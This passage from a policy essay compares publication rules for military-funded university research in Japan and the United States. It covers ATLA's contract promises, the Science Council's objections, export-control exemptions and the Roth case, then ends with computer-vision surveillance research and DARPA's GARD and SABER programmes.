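- It will not restrict researchers from publishing their results.
- It will not give them secret information.
- It will not make their results secret.

ATLA wrote all three promises into its model contract in February 2017. Researchers now only had to notify the agency before publishing. In an email that the Council released as *防衛省 防衛装備庁からの委託契約事務処理要領の公表についての連絡メール* (2017), ATLA extended the new terms to existing projects from 1 April. The promises came after the committee's questions but before the Council's formal statement of 24 March 2017.

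ATLA's promise that programme officers will not interfere in the research was in neither the December notice nor the February contract changes. Nishiyama (2021) quotes it from ATLA's website, together with the other three promises, in *Security and Research at University*. ATLA probably added it after March 2017, when the Council criticised officials' role in the projects, but the officers were still ATLA employees.

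The new contract was generous even by civilian standards. *各府省の委託研究の成果の公開手続き等について* (September 2016), by the Council's secretariat, compared ATLA's earlier terms with those of civilian funders. It found ATLA's restrictions not especially strict, although much depended on how ATLA used its advance check. NEDO, a civilian agency for energy and industrial technology, excluded unpublished papers and inventions without a patent application from its publication clause. NEDO could also designate valuable know-how as confidential, normally for five years. From February 2017, ATLA could do this only if the researchers asked.

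The defence ministry's contract had become at least as acceptable as NEDO's under the publication test, so a university that still wanted to refuse it needed a reason other than limits on publication.

One possible reason is that the ministry keeps advantages that other readers of the papers lack. Grant holders must report patentable results to it and, when it asks, let it use their inventions free of charge. If the two sides cannot agree on an unclear term, the grant holder must accept ATLA's view or sue.

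The promises also have no bearing on whether a result is safe to release. ATLA has given up the power to stop a paper, even one that would help a hostile army. Researchers have a right to publish but no duty to do so, so they may still withhold a dangerous result. The advance notice gives ATLA a chance to ask them to.

### The Science Council's objections

The Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) affirms the Council's 1950 vow never to take part in research for war, and its 1967 renewal of that vow for research with military purposes. The Council affirmed both out of remorse for scientists' wartime cooperation and concern that it could happen again. ATLA's promises cannot meet this objection, because a scientist who designed a weapon and published every detail would still break the vow.

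The Council also demanded autonomy for researchers, "especially the unrestricted publication of research results". It feared that the government might impose more confidentiality during and after a project. The promises largely address these concerns. The clause against making results secret has no end date, and researchers no longer need permission to publish. But the contract covers only the funded project, so it doesn't prevent the ministry from classifying later work that develops a result into equipment.

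The Council also worried about government influence over the direction of research. It objected that ATLA officials, not outside experts, managed the projects. The promise of non-interference partly answers this objection, but a researcher who hopes for another grant may follow an officer's advice without being ordered to. The promise also starts too late to affect the choice of subject. In its leaflet *安全保障技術研究推進制度のご案内*, the ministry excludes purely academic research and says the fund aims to secure Japan's technological superiority.

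That aim was one of the things the Council objected to, because ATLA selects projects likely to help develop defence equipment. In a paper for the Council's committee, *「安全保障と学術の関係-学術会議の立場」に関する私見*, Masahiro Sano of Meiji University develops this objection by separating the researchers' purpose from the funder's. The chemists in Toyohashi may want to protect factory workers from toxic gas while the ministry wants to protect soldiers. On this view, the fund conflicts with the 1967 vow even if every result also has a civilian use.

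Asonuma had argued that it no longer makes sense to divide advanced technology into military and civilian. Asonuma may be right about the technology, but that doesn't address Sano's point. The ministry's purpose is clear even when the technology could have either use, and none of the four promises changes that purpose.

The Council's next argument fits the fund less well. It warned that others may divert results to military and aggressive ends against the scientists' intentions, and concluded that researchers should judge the source of their funding carefully before they begin. Publication makes such diversion easier, but refusing ATLA's money would not prevent it. As Rees points out, a defence ministry can also read papers funded by a civilian agency. The risk of diversion is therefore a better reason to consider a project's subject carefully than its sponsor.

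The Council wanted the government to spend more on civilian research instead, and it asked universities to keep their research and teaching open to Japanese and foreign nationals. ATLA's first call allowed team members of any nationality but required project leaders to be Japanese citizens, so foreign scientists could not lead a project even though the right to publish let them read the results.

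Despite these objections, the Council did not tell universities to refuse the money. It asked each university to review the purpose, methods and possible uses of proposed military research, and asked academic societies to write guidelines. The committee that prepared the statement included Takashi Onishi, the president of Toyohashi University of Technology, which had won one of the first grants.

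Critics thought the Council's influence went further than its formal request. Nishiyama reads the statement as leaving the decision to universities while suggesting that they should not do the work. A column in the newspaper Sekai Nippo accuses the Council of creating an atmosphere in which universities could not take the ministry's money. University leaders could stop applications, because the first call, reproduced in the Council's *総会資料* (2016), required written consent from the head of the applicant's institution.

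In July 2022 the Council softened its position on dual-use technology. Asia Education Review reports that the Council said it was "unrealistic" to divide technologies clearly into those with and without defence uses, or to apply the same criteria to every case. The magazine describes this as a reversal that in effect approved dual-use research. The change was smaller than that in one respect, because the Council can accept that technologies have mixed uses and still object to a military sponsor's purpose or to officials managing the research.

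The Council's independence was by then in dispute, because the government had refused to appoint some of its nominated members. The government later proposed turning the Council from a state body into a separate corporation, and parliament passed the law in June 2025. While the plan was under discussion, Tomohiro Hyodo of Ritsumeikan University argued in *学術体制の「国策化」をねらう日本学術会議「法改正」問題* that new advisory committees on membership and management would bring science under state policy. Hyodo is a committed opponent of the plan, but the dispute does make the Council's recent positions harder to interpret, because a body under such pressure may be cautious for reasons other than the merits of military research.

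### Applications before and after the statement

The ministry gives annual figures up to 2025 in *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和７年度の応募状況について* (2025). Its count of universities includes technical colleges and research institutes that universities share. For 2026, the newspaper Sekai Nippo reports the number of university applications, and *Đại học Nhật Bản đổ xô xin tài trợ quốc phòng*, in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, gives the total number of applications.

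| Fiscal year | University applications | All applications | University share | Budget (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 109 | 53% | 0.3 |
| 2016 | 23 | 44 | 52% | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 22 | 104 | 21% | 11.0 |
| 2018 | 12 | 73 | 16% | 10.1 |
| 2019 | 9 | 101 | 9% | 10.1 |
| 2020 | 9 | 120 | 8% | 9.5 |
| 2021 | 12 | 91 | 13% | 10.1 |
| 2022 | 11 | 102 | 11% | 10.1 |
| 2023 | 23 | 119 | 19% | 11.2 |
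| 2024 | 44 | 203 | 22% | 10.4 |
| 2025 | 123 | 340 | 36% | 11.4 |
| 2026 | 291 | 560 | 52% | – |

University applications fell most steeply in 2016, before the Council's statement. But applications from companies and public research institutes also fell that year, and the universities' share hardly changed. Perhaps many potential applicants decided that the chance of a grant was too low to justify applying, since the fund had awarded only nine grants for 109 proposals.

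The 2017 round is a better test of the promises. The budget grew eighteenfold, applications from companies rose from 10 to 55, and those from public institutes rose from 11 to 27. Universities submitted 22, one fewer than the year before. The ministry's summary, *平成２９年度安全保障技術研究推進制度 応募概要* (2017), shows that the round opened on 29 March, five days after the Council's statement. ATLA had already put the right to publish into its contract. University researchers could apply for far more money on better terms, but most did not apply. Two years later, universities submitted only nine applications.

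The figures cannot show how many researchers objected themselves and how many were barred from applying by their university. Opinion within individual universities also remained divided. Nishiyama cites a December 2021 newspaper report that researchers had urged Utsunomiya University to drop a project under the fund, but that the university saw no problem with the project.

### Why universities came back

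The recovery since 2023 has been rapid. Sekai Nippo reports that universities won 60 per cent of the projects selected in 2026, and An ninh Thủ đô reports that 47 were selected. If both are right, universities won about 28 grants that year. According to Asia Education Review, ATLA had accepted the same number of university applications in the fund's first nine years combined.

ATLA's promises alone cannot explain why university applications rose when they did, because the contract included the right to publish throughout the years when applications were lowest. Researchers may have come to trust that right as colleagues published without trouble, and some might never have applied without it, but something else must also have changed after 2022.

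The fund's overall budget hardly changed either, but universities' need for money may have grown. Sekai Nippo lists funding and a research record useful to university management among their motives. In fiscal 2025 ATLA also added a ¥1 billion subsidy programme for research that scientists carry out on their own initiative. Universities had told the agency that they found it hard to apply for research it commissioned, Asia Education Review reports. Their applications nearly tripled that year. This suggests that control over the work mattered to them as well as the right to publish it, although the rise had begun two years before the subsidies.

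The security situation probably affected all kinds of applicants. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and drones and AI soon became prominent in the war. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, applications from companies and public institutes rose from 91 to 217. The Council had aimed its statement mainly at universities, so its softer position can explain little of the increase among companies.

University applications rose much faster over the same period, from 11 to 123, which suggests a cause specific to universities. The obvious candidate is the Council's 2022 position. Applications doubled in the following round, and university leaders who had cited the 2017 statement could now cite a more permissive one. But the largest increases came three and four years later. Universities may have needed that long to change their own rules, or the subsidies and the worsening security situation may have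 mattered more by then. Defence minister Shinjiro Koizumi sees a clear change in academics' attitude to national security, which is consistent with any of these explanations.

Most plausibly, the promises removed one obstacle, and universities returned after changes in the Council's position and public opinion weakened the others. The money offered in 2017 was not enough to attract them on its own, but it may have had more influence once accepting it became less controversial.

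### Security checks and permanent centres

For the 2026 round, ATLA added conditions on who takes part. Ryuta Hamamoto of TIMEWELL, which sells software for checking such conditions, summarises them in *In FY2026, Research Security Became an Application Requirement* (2026). The fund now falls under a government manual of December 2025 that is meant to stop sensitive technology from leaking abroad. Among other things, institutions must examine their researchers' links from the past three years, including joint papers, with people at institutions on official watch lists.

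The ministry's research security questionnaire for applicants (*研究セキュリティに関する質問票*) covers students as well as senior researchers. It uses the Japanese trade ministry's list of foreign users and a US screening list. The checks could affect many campuses. Nishiyama cites a 2020 Kyodo report that 45 Japanese universities had exchange agreements with seven Chinese universities involved in developing military equipment, and that nine had done joint research with them.

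The manual forbids discrimination by nationality and does not hold researchers responsible for a leak if they took the required measures. A false declaration is more serious. The Japan Science and Technology Agency, a civilian funder, warns in its 2026 guidelines that a breach of the manual may lead to a ban on future applications. Hamamoto finds that ATLA's guidelines have nearly the same structure.

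In its slides for the 2026 call, *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026), ATLA again promises not to limit publication or interfere in the research. A project can therefore pass the publication test even though a student's earlier joint paper with a Chinese laboratory counts as a risk. The checks are directly relevant to the Council's wish for research open to foreign nationals, but they do not distinguish the fund from civilian funding, because five research areas at the civilian agency have the same requirement.

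In 2026 the ministry also had plans beyond individual projects. Oh Young-sang of the South Korean news agency Newspim, citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that Japan wants defence research centres at universities and national research institutes by fiscal 2031. The ministry intends to include the first costs in its 2027 budget, choose a few institutions by open call, and provide buildings and research posts. A new government corporation that supports the defence industry would set up the centres, which would do basic research for future military equipment and be evaluated every five to ten years.

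The government wants permanent centres partly because the defence ministry has no national research institute of its own for long-term work. In 2021, Nishiyama suggested that Japan consider something like the US laboratories that are attached to universities but separate from teaching, where staff can work under confidentiality rules. Japan's centres would be inside existing institutions, and their researchers could count published results towards their academic careers.

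Under the plan, the ministry would leave publication unrestricted "in principle", a qualification that ATLA used in 2015 and dropped from its contracts in 2017. Unless the centres' contracts also drop it, the ministry could ask for exceptions. Researchers whose posts and laboratories depend on the ministry would find such requests harder to refuse than a professor with a three-year grant would.

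## The American rule for fundamental research

The right to publish had been federal policy in the United States since 1985, decades before Japan's defence ministry wrote it into its contracts in 2017. Some American universities had taken a similar position earlier, during protests against the Vietnam War. In April 1969 students occupied Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory, which did secret work on electronic warfare. Stanford then ended classified research on campus, and in 1970 it gave up control of the Stanford Research Institute, a contract laboratory with many military clients. MIT announced the same year that it would separate from its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for submarine missiles and the Apollo spacecraft. The laboratory became independent in 1973 and kept its defence work.

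These bans moved secret research off campus without ending it. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which does classified research at a separate site. Universities also continued to accept defence money for work they could publish, so the federal government paid for a great deal of open research that any foreign government could read.

### The Corson report

By the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building weapons with American technology. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation asked for a study of whether scientific communication needed controls. A panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published its findings in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

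The panel found a substantial and serious flow of technology to the Soviet Union, but no documented case of open scientific communication directly causing a critical loss. It was confident that equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and resale through other countries had done more damage. This evidence has a gap, because a Soviet engineer who learned something from a journal would leave no trace for investigators. The panel accepted that a large volume of information had passed through open channels.

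The panel worried more about know-how, the practical skill needed to make something work. It argued that published basic science rarely has a direct military use, but a manufacturing recipe can. People usually learn such skills by working for a long time with an experienced team, not from a paper or a short conversation, so a foreign visitor to a laboratory might gain far more than a foreign reader.

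The panel concluded that the vast majority of university research, basic or applied, should have no restrictions, and that the government should classify the rare exceptions. Between the two it saw a few "gray areas". It recommended limits there only if a technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing quickly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
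- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Some microelectronics research was the clearest candidate for restriction. Aerodynamics had obvious military uses but did not meet the conditions because the field was mature and changed slowly. Monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that bind to a single target, did not meet them because the panel saw no way they could produce a significant military advance. The conditions concerned Soviet military power, so a result useful mainly to terrorists would have stayed unrestricted.

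For research in the grey areas, a contract could bar citizens of designated countries from working on the project. It could also require researchers to send a manuscript to the funding agency at the same time as submitting it to a journal. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not order them. The panel wanted these terms in the contract rather than in export regulations so that researchers would know about them before they started. It also asked the government to keep a count of such restrictions.

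### Directive 189

President Reagan set the American rule in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued on 21 September 1985. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007) reproduces the directive's text.

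The directive requires a federal agency to decide whether to classify research before awarding a grant or contract for it. If the agency does not classify the work, it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, except where a statute provides for restrictions. Reagan cited the Corson panel's finding that universities contributed little to the leakage, but left out the panel's middle category.

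Secrecy is harder to impose when an agency must either classify research or leave it unrestricted. Once it classifies a project, it has to find researchers with security clearances and a site that will accept the work, which most universities will not. An agency with only mild concerns about a paper therefore has a strong reason to leave it alone. The protection is incomplete because the directive also requires agencies to review their grants periodically for possible classification. Researchers may lose the right to publish after they have begun, as Rees warned about European universities.

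The definition is also partly circular. Research counts as fundamental because scientists ordinarily publish the results, and the government leaves the results unrestricted because the research is fundamental. The definition does not depend on what a reader could do with the results.

### Why a veto forfeits the export exemption

In practice, the directive matters mainly because of export law. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use technology, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and related technical data. Under both, showing controlled data to a foreign citizen in an American laboratory counts as a "deemed export", even though the data never leaves the country. This may require a licence unless the person has permanent residence. A professor might need several licences to discuss controlled data with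 foreign doctoral students at a group meeting.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts fundamental research from export controls under conditions set out in its *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. The researchers must intend to publish the results and be free to do so without restriction. A sponsor may review a manuscript to remove proprietary information that it supplied, or to protect patent rights if this causes only a temporary delay. A general reminder that the government can classify research does not affect the exemption. But if the government can withhold permission to publish, the results lose the exemption until it lifts the restriction or approves their release. Research submitted for voluntary government review, which some cryptographers once accepted for their papers, remains exempt if the researchers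 follow the outcome.

This condition exists because requiring a licence to tell one student something that everybody will be able to read next year would protect very little. If a sponsor can stop publication, however, the information may never become public, so the government has a reason to control who hears it.

The arms rules, known as ITAR, are stricter. Under their text in the 2016 Code of Federal Regulations, university research stops being fundamental if the university or its researchers accept other restrictions on publication. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, showed the same wording in February 2026.

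The exemption covers what the researchers produce but not everything they use. If a company gives a university controlled design data for a project, the data remain controlled even if the university is free to publish its own findings.

### One laser project under two contracts

Suppose the Air Force pays a university to study how heat distorts the beam of a high-power laser, and the technology is on a control list. One of the doctoral students on the project is a foreign citizen without permanent residence. The contract could take two forms. The first gives the Air Force 30 days to comment on each manuscript. The second contains the 1991 version of a standard Defense Department clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, which universities call "the 7000 clause". It forbids the university to release any unclassified information about the contract without written approval, which the university must request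 at least 45 days before release.

| | Comments only | Written approval required |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a paper appears | The researchers | The Air Force contracting officer |
| Status of the results | Fundamental research, exempt | Subject to export controls |
| The foreign student sees new data | No licence | Licence may be necessary |
| The professor sends a draft to a co-author abroad | No licence | Licence may be necessary |
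| The student submits an open thesis | When it is ready | After the Air Force approves it |

The laser, the sponsor and the experiments are the same under both contracts, but the approval clause changes the project's legal status from the start, even if the Air Force never refuses a paper. An official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) makes the same distinction. A researcher needs no licence to send a paper to a foreign publisher, but the result would differ if a sponsor had restricted its publication.

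Export law therefore gives universities a practical reason to insist on the right to publish. Even an administrator who cares little about academic freedom may refuse the second contract, because accepting it would require the university to obtain licences for its students or keep them off the project.

### The return of the grey zone

Under the directive, the second contract should be rare, but universities began reporting more such clauses in 2001. Nobody had kept the count that the Corson panel wanted, and the White House science office had little evidence beyond anecdotes. The Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which represents universities on federal research rules, therefore set up a task force of 20 universities to collect cases.

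The universities reported restrictive clauses from August 2003 to February 2004. The AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards* analysed 138 of the 180 reports and excluded classified contracts, non-research work, and private funding. COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008) compares this survey with a second one of the same universities, held from July to December 2007.

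| | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on publication | 105 | 91 |
| *of which the 7000 clause* | *47* | *44* |
| Limits on foreign citizens | 29 | 26 |
| Explicit export-control clauses | – | 26 |
| Other limits on access or release | 4 | 37 |
| **All restrictive clauses** | **138** | **180** |
| Awards that universities refused | 15 | 16 |

Limits on publication had become slightly less common by 2007, but newer kinds of restriction raised the total. These included clauses on "sensitive but unclassified" information. For one award with such a clause, project staff had to provide fingerprints and personal information for background checks.

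In the first survey, universities accepted 40 clauses as written, negotiated new wording for 60 and refused 15 awards, while 23 cases were still open. Of the 74 cases with data on timing, 55 took more than a month to settle, and 22 of those took more than three months. One university told its industrial partner at the outset that it could not accept limits on publication or foreign citizens. It then spent seven months negotiating the publication clause, after which the Defense Department insisted on excluding foreigners.

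Nineteen of the 20 universities had a formal policy against publication restrictions, yet together the 20 accepted 29 such restrictions unchanged. Two universities accounted for 16 of the 18 cases in which a university accepted the 7000 clause. Some universities said that the research was valuable and that the clause was unlikely to harm students. A university's announced publication test is therefore only modest evidence of what its contracts contain.

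Many clauses reached universities by accident. In the first survey, 31 of the 47 instances of the 7000 clause came through defence companies, which had to put similar terms in their subcontracts, so conditions meant for manufacturers also applied to university laboratories. Contracting officers also varied in how well they understood the rules, and some added restrictions as a precaution.

The surveys come from associations that were campaigning against these clauses. They also omit the total number of awards, so it is unclear whether 180 clauses were a large or a tiny share of the universities' contracts. But they establish that agencies kept using the middle category the directive had left out.

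The Defense Department responded on 26 June 2008 with a memorandum that restated the directive, which AAU attributed partly to the survey. On 24 May 2010 Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defence, issued a nearly identical memorandum, which Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists quotes in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research* (2010). Carter wrote that classification was the "only appropriate mechanism" for controlling fundamental research, and told officials not to manage such projects in ways that brought them under export controls. Aftergood could not tell what had prompted the second memorandum, but the most likely reason is that contracting officers were still adding the clauses.

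Carter's memorandum also had a wider exception than Reagan's directive, allowing restrictions provided for in regulations and executive orders as well as those in statutes. Six months later, President Obama issued an executive order creating controlled unclassified information (CUI), a single category to replace the many "sensitive but unclassified" labels. CUI is narrower than those labels because agencies may use it only where a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protection, but it gives a permanent legal status to information that is neither classified nor free to release.

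Universities now try to keep fundamental research out of this category by getting the agency's written agreement. According to its *Federal Clauses that May be Problematic*, the University of Texas at El Paso treats a project involving "covered defense information", such as export-controlled data, as restricted unless the contracting officer confirms in writing that the results come from fundamental research.

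### The conviction of J. Reece Roth

J. Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for treating restricted research as if it were open. Roth studied plasmas, electrically charged gases that can alter the flow of air over a wing. In 2004 the Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company he partly owned, to develop plasma devices for controlling small military drones. The Sixth Circuit set out the facts of the case when it rejected his appeal in *United States v. Roth* (2011).

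Roth signed a subcontract that acknowledged export controls on the second phase of the work and barred foreign citizens from the project. He nevertheless had a Chinese doctoral student work on it, and the student eventually received the company's weekly reports. When Roth proposed an Iranian student as a replacement, the university's export control officer concluded that the data were controlled and warned him not to take any abroad. In May 2006 Roth took a report and a laptop to China on a lecture tour, with more project files on a flash drive. He also had the Chinese student send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

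Roth had told the export control officer that the subject of his research was already in the public domain. On appeal he argued that the data were not yet military, because the next tests would use a commercially available aircraft. The judges ruled that the arms rules cover every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone. They also held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the official munitions list.

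The professor received a 48-month prison sentence, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. He began serving it in 2012, after his appeals failed. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* describes his conviction as the first for a deemed export.

The case shows one limit of the exemption. Research by a professor and a doctoral student in a campus laboratory is not fundamental if the contract restricts who may see the results. Roth could have published general findings on plasma physics from an unrestricted grant, perhaps with the same students. His guilt also did not depend on whether the data helped China. He was convicted of exporting the files on his laptop and flash drive even though nobody opened them during the trip.

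### The case for tighter security

Critics of the directive worry more about research that does qualify as fundamental. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on China, identifies about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Defense Department support and involved Chinese institutions. More than 700 of them, just over half, had partners in what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), puts the number with such partners at about 800 and the funding for all the projects at more than $2.5 billion.

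The committee's staff searched publication databases for these papers, then traced the Chinese authors and institutions, mostly through Chinese-language sources. The category of defence-linked partners is broad. It includes the National University of Defense Technology, which reports directly to China's Central Military Commission and co-published a 2025 paper on two-dimensional materials with researchers funded by the US Air Force and Navy. It also includes Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a large general university, because a Chinese defence agency helps administer it. In either case, a count of shared papers cannot measure how much military knowledge was transferred.

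The House Select Committee on China's best argument, which does not depend on the count, is that a research partnership gives partners far more than the papers it produces. They see raw data and unpublished findings, learn laboratory techniques and can ask experts about their own parallel projects. The committee cites a Chinese doctoral student in an Air Force-funded laboratory at Duke University who encouraged a partnership with a Chinese laboratory and allegedly transferred unpublished work on "invisibility cloaks". Duke lost patent opportunities and the chance to be first to publish some of its own findings. The Corson panel made much the same point about know-how in 1982, so Americans who cite the panel to defend openness should take this objection seriously.

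Another example is a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to the document, a 12-year partnership with an American professor helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. The professor had also worked on Defense Department projects. The document may overstate how much the partnership helped, but it shows that a Chinese state body valued the partnership for military reasons.

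The committee calls Directive 189 "outdated" and objects that individual researchers and programme managers often decide what counts as fundamental. Both have reasons to prefer the open category, since researchers want to publish and managers want as many applicants as possible. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill to deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with institutions that are controlled by foreign adversaries and pose a security risk. *Containment Breach*, a later investigation with the House intelligence committee, found about 4,350 papers with Chinese partners and Energy Department support, roughly 2,200 of them with defence-linked partners.

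In January 2026 the War Department, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, banned fundamental research grants to companies on its list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. It also ordered a shared database of risk reviews, more spot checks of awards and, where feasible, automated vetting. The ban is much narrower than the committee wanted, because it stops the department from funding listed companies but does not by itself stop a grant holder from writing a paper with one.

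Like the security checks that Japan added the same year, these measures concern the people and institutions involved in the research. They do not give the department a veto over papers.

### What openness returns

The Corson panel accepted that adversaries would learn from American science, but expected the United States to gain more. It called this strategy "security by accomplishment". Open criticism exposes errors, and researchers in one field find methods they need in another. The panel's main historical example was the transistor. American engineers freely shared what they knew about it in the early 1950s, and the panel credited this openness for the country's lead in electronics and computing, in both military and civilian equipment.

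The National Research Council describes how DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, reversed course on networks of small wireless sensors. DARPA funded the research in the 1990s and created a lively academic field, but later classified or restricted much of the technology. Academic work on security applications such as border monitoring withered, while the National Science Foundation paid for scientific uses that revealed limitations in the original military concept. The account comes from people who wanted fewer restrictions, but it is plausible that the restrictions deprived the military of researchers who might have found the flaws in its designs.

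The panel based its argument partly on Soviet weaknesses. Soviet weapons designers were conservative, secrecy separated them from their own scientists, and American industry could absorb new technology faster. China is a harder case because it has a far stronger manufacturing industry and a policy of moving civilian technology into its armed forces. But it also produces much more science of its own than the Soviet Union did in microelectronics or computing. Restrictions on American papers achieve less when Chinese laboratories can make the same discoveries, and the panel's fourth condition would now rule out many such restrictions.

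The committee notes that no comprehensive study supports the claim that Americans gain as much from these partnerships as their Chinese colleagues do. It also asks the Defense Department for a damage assessment, which means the losses have not been measured either. The case for openness is strongest for published results, which American laboratories can also use, and weaker for long visits and joint laboratories, where a partner may learn things that are never published.

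### Dangerous results under the exemption

The dispute over China is about military advantage, and the American rule handles other dangers even less well. If a civilian virologist is free to publish a method for making a virus spread more easily, the results count as fundamental research and fall outside the Commerce Department's export controls. Other federal laws restrict work with dangerous pathogens, but this exemption depends only on whether the researcher is free to publish. By contrast, the Dutch government required an export licence for a bird flu paper in 2012.

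American regulators have made a few exceptions based on what a reader could do with published information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a file that a machine tool can use directly to make certain firearms remains controlled even after someone posts it online, as does some published encryption software. For most other unclassified research, the export exemption depends on whether the contract leaves the researchers free to publish.

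## How computer vision research moves between civilian and military use

Computer vision is the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. Researchers in the field publish much of their work openly, so American export law would usually treat that work as fundamental research. The field is a good place to check two assumptions behind the publication test: that open civilian research stays harmless and that military-funded research is closed.

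### From published papers to surveillance patents

*Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew, Cheng and colleagues, Nature, 2025) traced papers in the field to later patents. The study covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, most of which concerned detecting humans, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, Nature Asia (2025) reports, and the United States and China produced far more of these papers than any other country. Uses of the technology include recognising faces, detecting people while they shop or attend group events, and analysing homes, streets and offices.

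The researchers also annotated a random subset of 100 papers and patents by hand. Of these, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about humans. The researchers read the texts themselves partly because authors in the field often refer to people as "objects", which a search for words such as "person" would miss. In an interview about an earlier version of the study for 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Cheng said that this language makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people.

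The 90 per cent figure covers more than surveillance. A driverless car has to detect pedestrians, for example, so a paper on that problem also involves extracting data about humans. Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) is more careful about patents, saying that most of them "can be used" in surveillance technologies. It is a matter of judgement whether that group includes a method that counts passengers on a platform but could also track shoppers.

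Patents are also a poor measure of what anyone has built. Companies patent many ideas they never turn into products, and a security agency can use a published method without patenting anything. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, not their share of the field, so if the whole field had also grown fivefold, surveillance would have been no more prominent in the 2010s than in the 1990s.

Despite these doubts, the numbers are large enough to support the link. If most of the 23,000 patents can be used for surveillance, and a stricter definition excluded half of those, more than 5,000 would remain. In a commentary published with the study, Jathan Sadowski wrote that it revealed close ties between academic research and surveillance by armed forces, police and companies.

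It is harder to say how much open publication contributed, because Kalluri and colleagues' patent links cannot show how often a company would have developed the same method without the paper. Some surveillance is also beneficial, such as a search for a lost child. But the patents weaken one argument for openness, that everybody gains equally from a published result. A company that patents an application of an open paper can stop its competitors from using that application, even though they can all read the paper.

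### An open toolbox for military drones

Armed forces can also adapt AI software that others have released. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is free software for measuring how well an AI model withstands attempts to deceive it, and for making the model more resilient. IBM later worked with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office on an extended version called HEART. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, HEART emphasises the Pentagon's needs in areas including drones and surveillance.

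The toolbox tests a drone's AI and is not itself a weapon, but the Pentagon still benefited from being able to build on existing work. The code for HEART, the military version, is also open, so it too would pass the publication test.

The Pentagon had also helped to pay for IBM's original toolbox. DARPA funded improvements to it through its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) and released the results publicly. DARPA's later SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) also concerns attacks on AI, but has very different rules on publication.

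### What DARPA promised in GARD

In February 2019, DARPA invited proposals for a theory of why AI models are vulnerable to deception, defences that work against many kinds of attack, and realistic ways to test them. In the call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA expected researchers to be able to meet these goals through fundamental research, and did not anticipate "publication restrictions of any kind" on such work. It wanted the results to include papers, source code and a testbed that other organisations could use.

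DARPA could promise this partly because it had limited the subject. It told researchers to rely on already published attacks rather than develop new ones. Military systems and datasets were out of scope, and the test scenarios would not imitate any particular weapon or vehicle.

The promise was conditional. DARPA could require researchers to get its permission before publishing if a project was likely to reveal military systems' performance or manufacturing technologies critical to defence. The standard terms also still included the 7000 clause, which forbids universities to release information without approval. That clause would have no effect while the work remained fundamental research, but the safeguards for controlled information would apply if the nature of the work changed. Universities therefore had to monitor projects for such changes.

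In practice GARD was very open. DARPA (2021) announced a public testbed and toolbox from a group that included IBM, Google Research and the University of Chicago. GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, said in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that all the programme's research was public, that universities did most of it, and that foreign universities could apply. Academic partners developed most of the defensive algorithms, and companies did most of the work on testing.

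### What SABER requires

DARPA's SABER programme began with a call for proposals in March 2025. It will last two years and test AI in autonomous ground vehicles and drones under battlefield conditions. DARPA wants a "red team", a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) presents this as a way to give soldiers AI they can trust.

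In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA said it expected researchers to need its permission before publishing any information or results. The possible reasons it gave were that fundamental research might be unable to meet the programme's goals or that the work might reveal how military systems perform. The second reason is almost the same as the condition DARPA had reserved in GARD, but SABER concerned equipment that the armed forces meant to use.

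| | GARD | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI methods in general | AI in battlefield vehicles and drones |
| Publication | No restrictions expected on fundamental research | DARPA must approve first |
| Controlled information | Safeguards do not apply to fundamental research | Work at unclassified, controlled and SECRET levels |
| Security clearances | Not among the eligibility rules | SECRET clearance for field exercises and key staff |
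| Foreign organisations | May take part, subject to export and security rules | May not take part |

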